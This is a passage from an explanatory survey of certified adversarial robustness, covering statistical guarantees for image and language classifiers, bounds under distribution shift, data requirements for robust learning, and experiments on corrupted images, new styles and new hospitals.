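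Feng and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images with α = 0.10 and ζ = 0.05. A model passes under their formula, ignoring the allowance for the search, if no setting succeeds on more than about 80 images. A model whose true risk is above 10% then has at most a 5% chance of passing. In tests of nine models, larger networks had lower p-values than smaller ones of the same type, and vision transformers did better than convolutional networks.

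Unlike a bare test score, the guarantee covers new images from the same distribution. But it holds for only one attack, with one limit on the size of the change, and a model that passes may fail against a better attack. An inaccurate model can also pass. If a model mislabels 95% of clean images, its adversarial risk cannot exceed 5%, because the definition counts only images that it labeled correctly before the attack. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that PROSAC does not control how often a safe model fails the test.

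### Language models and random changes

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, derive a similar bound for language models that answer classification questions. They consider changes that leave a prompt's meaning alone, such as typing errors, invisible characters and different formatting. A prompt receives a certificate if the correct answer leads by enough that it will survive a random change of this kind with probability of at least 1 − φ. If s of m calibration prompts have certificates, then with probability at least 1 − ψ over the choice of those prompts,

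P(correct answer on a new, randomly changed prompt) ≥ (1 − φ) × (s/m − √(ln(2/ψ) / (2m)))

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. This bound includes correctness, because the certificates use the true answers.

With φ = 0.1 and ψ = 0.05, the values that Zhou and colleagues used, the bound is 0.9 × (0.64 − 0.16), or about 43%, if 45 of 70 prompts have certificates. The 0.16 is a correction for the small sample. Even if all 70 prompts had certificates, the bound would be only 75%.

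Zhou and colleagues obtained mostly low guarantees for three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On tasks where the models scored at least 70% on unchanged prompts, the less conservative of their two calculations gave average guarantees between 0.4% and 19%, depending on the model and the type of change. They found that random changes shift a model's internal scores in a consistent direction. Subtracting an estimate of this shift raised the averages to between 4.6% and 42.8%.

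These guarantees cover only random changes, such as accidental typing errors. An answer that stays the same under 90% of random changes may still change under the other 10%, and someone can deliberately search for a typing error that changes it.

### When future inputs come from a different source

All of these results assume that future inputs come from the distribution that supplied the sample. Blohm and colleagues also prove a version for a *distribution shift*, in which the two distributions differ. They measure the difference by the total variation distance Λ, the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. If one future input in a thousand comes from a new source unlike anything in the sample, and the rest come from the old one, then Λ = 0.001. The bound on the share of confident predictions that are fragile becomes

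(ε + Λ) / (p_min − Λ)

The table below keeps ε = 0.0001 and compares p_min = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, with p_min = 0.4, which restricts the claim to confidence levels that at least 40% of inputs reach.

| Λ | Bound for p_min = 0.01 | Bound for p_min = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.03% |
| 0.0001 | 2% | 0.05% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 0.3% |
| 0.005 | 102% | 1.3% |

With p_min = 0.01, a shift affecting one input in a thousand weakens the guarantee from 1% to 12%. A shift affecting one in two hundred makes it worthless, because the bound reaches 100% or more. The bound rises this fast because it must cover the worst case, in which all the new inputs are fragile and all fall in the small group of very confident predictions. A larger p_min makes the guarantee far less sensitive to such shifts, but the guarantee then covers only lower confidence thresholds, where less robust inputs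 reduce the distance ρ that the engineer can promise.

The experiments themselves shifted from noisy validation images to real test images. The gap of at least 0.33 between MNIST test images, mentioned in the first section, is more than ten times the standard deviation of the added noise. Noisy copies of validation digits therefore almost never match test digits, so the total variation distance between the two distributions must be close to 1, which makes the bound useless.

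The proof depends only on the distance between the two distributions of confidence and robustness, which can be much smaller than the distance between the images. The 211 consistent runs suggest that this distance was small, but Blohm and colleagues do not estimate it.

### Measuring a shift by how far inputs move

Total variation doesn't account for how similar two images are. If a new camera makes every photograph slightly darker, the old and new photographs may never coincide, in which case the total variation distance is 1 even though the change is trivial. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

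An earlier method by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, also gives bounds for all distributions within a Wasserstein distance. Its efficient training procedure needs a smooth network, which rules out the most common type of unit, and its guarantees are for small to moderate shifts. Kumar and colleagues' method works with any network. It adds random noise to each input once and returns the network's label for the noisy version, without the repeated votes of randomized smoothing. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a shift of Wasserstein distance w, they prove that accuracy changes by at most

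2Φ(w/(2σ)) − 1

where Φ is the bell-curve function from the previous section. The noise turns each input into a cloud of possible inputs. If an input moves only a little, its old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the network must have a similar chance of being right on both. The limit on the change also grows more and more slowly with distance, so moving a few inputs a long way cannot do more harm than moving every input by the average amount.

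Kumar and colleagues measure color shifts on a scale where 1 means doubling the intensity of one color relative to the others. If σ = 1 and new images differ from old ones by an average of 0.5, equivalent to making red about 41% stronger, accuracy can fall by at most 2Φ(0.25) − 1, or about 20 percentage points. A classifier with 80% accuracy on the old images therefore keeps at least 60%. For changes of hue, they use noise that is equally likely to rotate the colors by any angle, and the guaranteed accuracy does not fall, however large the shift. Computing a certificate for a whole distribution of CIFAR-10 images took about 25 seconds.

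The same theorem covers attacks with a limited *average* L2 change. The bound on overall accuracy holds even if the attacker leaves most images unchanged and concentrates the changes on the vulnerable ones, but it doesn't guarantee robustness for any particular image.

The theorem also assumes that the correct labels stay the same when the inputs change. The relevance of the guarantee depends on the chosen distance. On the color scale, two images are infinitely far apart unless one is a recolored version of the other, so the guarantee doesn't cover photographs of new scenes. Kumar and colleagues say their distances may not suit changes in weather, facial expressions or user preferences.

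### Who could know the size of the shift

Both bounds require a value for Λ or w. A camera manufacturer may know how much color balance varies between its sensors, and can use that variation to limit w. For an attack, the average allowance is an assumption about the attacker, like the radius r in the previous section. When a hospital buys a new scanner or an app gains users in another country, nobody knows the distance in advance, and estimating it requires a sample from the new source.

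Once that sample exists, the engineer can usually learn more from it than from a shift bound. The engineer can label 500 of the new images and compute certified accuracy on them, which estimates certified accuracy on the new source to within about 4 points without knowing how far that source is from the old one. Shift bounds are therefore most useful when an engineer understands how the inputs will change but has not yet collected any of the changed inputs.

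## Experiments: how certified robustness holds up on new and shifted data

When nobody can say in advance how far future inputs will differ from the sample, the remaining evidence comes from experiments. Researchers train a classifier to be robust on one set of images and measure how robust it is on others. These experiments bear on a question Goodfellow and Papernot left open in 2017, which is whether a "no free lunch" theorem rules out robustness near unseen inputs.

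### Does a "no free lunch" limit apply?

In the original theorem, published in 1996, David Wolpert showed that every classification algorithm has the same ordinary accuracy on new test points when averaged over all possible datasets. Goodfellow and Papernot noted that this result does not apply directly to attacks. An attack that makes small changes to an input makes sense only where those changes should not alter the label, but Wolpert's average includes datasets where they should. They thought that either attackers might have a lasting advantage because predicting labels for new points is statistically hard, or defenders might have one for a broad class of problems.

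Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, gave a partial answer by analyzing two artificial kinds of data. In the first, each input x has a label y of +1 or −1 and consists of a fixed pattern plus noise:

x = yθ + noise,  where noise ~ N(0, σ²I)

The pattern θ has d values, typically about 1 in size, and the learner does not know it. Suppose d = 10,000, every value of θ is +1 or −1, and σ = 5. The learner sees one example, multiplies it by its label to get weights w, and classifies new inputs by the sign of the weighted sum w·x. At each pixel the noise is five times as large as the pattern, but over 10,000 pixels it mostly cancels out. For new inputs labeled +1, the sum averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so its sign is almost always right.

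If an attacker can change every pixel by 0.25, a twentieth of the noise level, they can move each pixel against the sign of its weight so that the changes add up instead of canceling. This lowers the sum by about 10,200, and the classifier gets about half of the new inputs wrong. Averaging four examples to compute w is enough to fix this problem, because the average contains less noise for the attacker to exploit.

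The number of examples needed for robustness grows with the input size d. Schmidt and colleagues let σ grow in proportion to the fourth root of d, so that one example always suffices for 1% ordinary error. For an L∞ attack of size ε, within a certain range, they proved that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d suffices for 1% error under attack, and that with fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm does much better than guessing. Multiplying the number of pixels by 100 therefore multiplies the data needed for robustness by about 10, ignoring the logarithm.

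The second proof covers every algorithm because the attacker uses the training examples, not the classifier, to compute a best estimate of θ. If every value in that estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs labeled +1 and add it to inputs labeled −1. No algorithm trained only on those examples can then distinguish the two groups.

In the second kind of data, every pixel is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. One example is again enough for ordinary accuracy. Here it is also enough for robustness, because the classifier can first round each pixel to the nearer of +1 and −1, which undoes any change smaller than 1.

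So the amount of data that robustness requires depends on the data's structure. Even for the first kind of data, a robust classifier exists and can be learned from enough examples. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, like the second kind, and Schmidt and colleagues needed far fewer of them for robustness when they added a rounding layer. The same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10's color photographs. There, a network trained to resist attacks correctly labeled about 87% of clean test images but only 47% of attacked ones, about 50 points below its score on attacked training images.

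### Bounds computed from the training data

Learning theory tries to bound this kind of gap without a test set. Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, prove such a bound for a variant of randomized smoothing that adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the input. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples,

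P(wrong label somewhere within the radius) ≤ training error with margin γ + C × √((Φ + ln(nm/δ)) / (m − 1))

The first term on the right is the share of training inputs for which the true label does not win by a margin of γ. Here n is the number of layers, Φ depends on the weights, and C is an unspecified constant. The radius depends on the input's vote shares and on the layers' Lipschitz bounds.

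Trying the formulas on a small example shows how far they are from practical use. Take a two-label network with three layers of 784 units, each with a Lipschitz bound of 1, and 60,000 training images of 784 pixels with an L2 length of at most 10. Let γ = 1. For an input whose winning label has 99% of the votes, the radius is about 0.000003. That is more than a thousand times smaller than changing one pixel by one brightness step. The second term of the bound is at least 4,700 × C, so it exceeds 100% unless C is below about 0.0002. (An earlier step in the proof has a factor of 4 in front of a similar square root.)

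Jin and colleagues instead use the bound to guide training. Smaller layer bounds improve both the radius and the error term, so the researchers add a penalty that shrinks these layer bounds. They measure a modest gain in certified robustness on test images.

Loose bounds are a general problem. In 2017 Goodfellow and Papernot wrote that guarantees from statistical learning theory were often too conservative for engineers to use. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) study bounds based on how much a trained network changes when one training example is replaced. They find that hand-derived bounds of this kind are vacuous even for small networks. Their method uses a verifier to track the effect of the replacement through training. The resulting bounds are orders of magnitude tighter, but they apply to ordinary loss, not certified robustness. For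 certified accuracy, a fresh labeled test sample gives a far more useful number than Jin and colleagues' theorem does.

Theory can also show when a gap is unavoidable. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, consider networks that predict a number from data with noisy labels. If the noise has variance s², the training error is R, the Lipschitz bound is L and the attack has size ρ, then error under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

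s² − (√R + Lρ)²

With s² = 0.25, R = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.16. A network that has memorized noise looks more robust on its training data than it can be on new data, and a small Lipschitz bound does not prevent this.

### The generalization gap in practice

In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) tried to close the gap by generating more training images. They sampled 1 to 10 million images from a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. Each pass through the data used 70% generated and 30% real images. The table gives the best certified accuracy for each of four network designs, all using Lipschitz-type certificates.

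| Network | Distance and radius | Without generated images | With generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞-dist Net | L∞, 8/255 | 34.25% | 37.53% |
| SortNet | L∞, 8/255 | 39.72% | 41.78% |
| LOT | L2, 36/255 | 64.53% | 69.05% |
| GloroNet | L2, 36/255 | 65.21% | 68.12% |

The largest gain from generated images that Altstidl and colleagues report on CIFAR-10 is 5.28 percentage points, for a SortNet whose certified accuracy rose from 36.50% to 41.78%. That SortNet lacked dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off units during training. A SortNet with dropout had already reached 39.72% without generated images, so the improvement over the best earlier setup was about 2 points. Altstidl and colleagues also warn that a different random seed or a small change to the training schedule can move certified accuracy by 0.5 to 1 point.

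Generated images helped most with the networks that had overfitted most. The measure of overfitting was the *generalization gap*, here the difference between accuracy on clean training images and clean test images. Removing dropout from one SortNet widened this gap from about 4 to 13 points and lowered its certified accuracy, but with generated images the version without dropout did better than the version with it. The generated images closed most of the gap in every design. Using 10 million worked little better than using 1 million.

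These results are consistent with the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues, which applies to every learning algorithm, including one that trains an image generator on its examples and then learns from the generated images. The generator was trained only on the same 50,000 images, so the gains show that earlier training methods had not made full use of them.

These results also suggest that a shortage of data was no longer the main problem for these networks. The gap between training and test performance was mostly closed, yet the best SortNet labeled only 55% of clean test images correctly, so it cannot have done much better on its training images. Larger networks and longer training raised certified accuracy further for LOT and GloroNet. For SortNet, the generated images also enlarged the certified radii around images it labeled wrongly, which made its mistakes more stable.

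Tuning can reduce overfitting without extra images. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (*CTBENCH*, 2025) retrained networks with six published methods for certified L∞ robustness and found that the published settings often overfitted. They strengthened a penalty on large weights until training and validation scores roughly matched. With this and other corrections, certified accuracy rose in almost all cases, and newer methods' advantage over older ones shrank at large radii.

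The six methods also fail on many of the same images. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, none of them produced a correct, certified label for 452 of the 10,000 test digits. If their failures had been independent, the expected number would have been zero. Even picking the right network for each digit would give a certified accuracy of only 95.5%, compared with 94.0% for the best single network, so running several certified networks side by side adds little protection.

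### Corrupted images, new styles and another hospital

All the test images so far came from the same source as the training images. Under a distribution shift, each certificate remains valid because its proof concerns only the network and the input being certified. But the shift can change how often the predicted label is right and how large the certified radius is.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured both effects with the average certified radius, which counts a wrong label as a radius of zero. They certified smoothed classifiers on copies of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as static, blur, fog and frost. For the standard training method, which adds random noise to the training images, the average radius fell 21% on CIFAR-10, from 0.461 to 0.363, and 57% on ImageNet, from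 0.600 to 0.256.

On CIFAR-10, the drop in average radius depended heavily on the type of corruption. Corruptions that vary from pixel to pixel, like static, reduced the radius by only 6%. Those that vary slowly across the image, like fog and changes in brightness, reduced it by 35%, and by up to 56% at high severity. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the training noise, which resembles static and so prepares the network only for corruptions of that kind. When they trained other networks on images altered across the whole range, from pixel-to-pixel changes to slow ones, the average radius on corrupted images rose to 0.460, almost what the standard method achieves on clean ones.

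A year later, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*. They trained smoothed classifiers on three of four image styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and certified them on the fourth. The average certified radius fell by only about 6%. They then trained a classifier to detect tumors in tissue images from several hospitals and tested it on images from another hospital. Certified accuracy fell four times as much as it had between styles.

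Ordinary accuracy can hide such a loss. In a related test on the hospital images, Alhamoud and colleagues trained networks to resist attacks and then attacked them, without computing certificates. Accuracy on clean images fell from 95% at the familiar hospitals to 91% at the new one, while accuracy under attack fell from 83% to 61%.

More recently, Mao and colleagues tested whether training for certificates also helps with corruptions that no certificate covers. They measured plain accuracy on corrupted MNIST digits as a share of accuracy on clean digits. Certified training helped with many corruptions, including one that reduces each digit to its outline, but did badly when the brightness changed. A method's rank in certified accuracy did not predict its rank on corrupted digits. This MNIST result is weak evidence because the six methods' certified accuracies at radius 0.3 all lie between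 93.6% and 94.0%. Mao and colleagues report consistent results on CIFAR-10, where the methods' certified accuracies differ by up to 8 percentage points at the smaller of two radii.

### Why the results differ

| Study | Change in the images | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | CIFAR-10 corruptions | average certified radius | down 21% |
| Sun and colleagues | ImageNet corruptions | average certified radius | down 57% |
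| Alhamoud and colleagues | new visual style | average certified radius | down about 6% |
| Alhamoud and colleagues | new hospital | certified accuracy | down four times as much as for a new style |
| Mao and colleagues | MNIST corruptions | plain accuracy relative to clean accuracy | better or worse, depending on the corruption |

Part of the disagreement between the first two studies comes from the training data. Alhamoud and colleagues trained on several styles at once and altered the images during training, while Sun and colleagues found the large drops in networks trained on one source with added noise. When Sun and colleagues varied their training images more, the drop on CIFAR-10 shrank from 21% to 14%, but the drop on ImageNet was still 47%.

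The shifts also differ in their effect on contrast, since fog reduces it but a cartoon can have as much as a photograph. Halving the contrast of all images halves the L2 distance between any two of them, which leaves less room for a large certified radius with any classifier. Sun and colleagues doubt that the corruptions are simply too hard, because networks built for robustness without certificates kept high accuracy on every group of corruptions. But that accuracy does not show how large a certified radius was possible.

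The averages may not be comparable either. Alhamoud and colleagues describe theirs as the average radius of correctly classified images. If they excluded misclassified images instead of counting them as zero, the 6% does not include the loss of accuracy. Mao and colleagues did not measure certificates on corrupted images, so their results neither support nor contradict the other two studies on that point.

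### Shifts that nobody has tried

Such an experiment estimates certified accuracy or average certified radius for the shifts it includes. With thousands of images per corruption, the estimates are precise. Extending them to a different shift requires a reason to expect similar behavior, and the obvious reasons have proved unreliable.

A training method that does better than another on one set of shifts can do worse on a different set. Sun and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a popular method of varying training images, on two collections of corruptions. Its average certified radius was larger than the standard method's on the first collection (0.372 versus 0.363) but smaller on the second (0.304 versus 0.314).

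Visual similarity is another. Alhamoud and colleagues compared the styles using a standard statistical measure of how much two sets of images differ. Photographs were the furthest from the other three styles, yet certified robustness carried over to them best, and for shifted images the average radius was even larger than on the training styles. (The networks in their setup had started out with training on ImageNet photographs, which may have helped.)

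Adding more test images does not solve this problem, because the shifts themselves need to be sampled. Suppose a classifier keeps its certified accuracy on all 15 corruptions in a collection. If those 15 were a random draw from the shifts it will meet in use, the calculation behind the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 18% of such shifts. But researchers choose corruptions that are easy to simulate and cover a range of effects, so even this weak bound does not apply.
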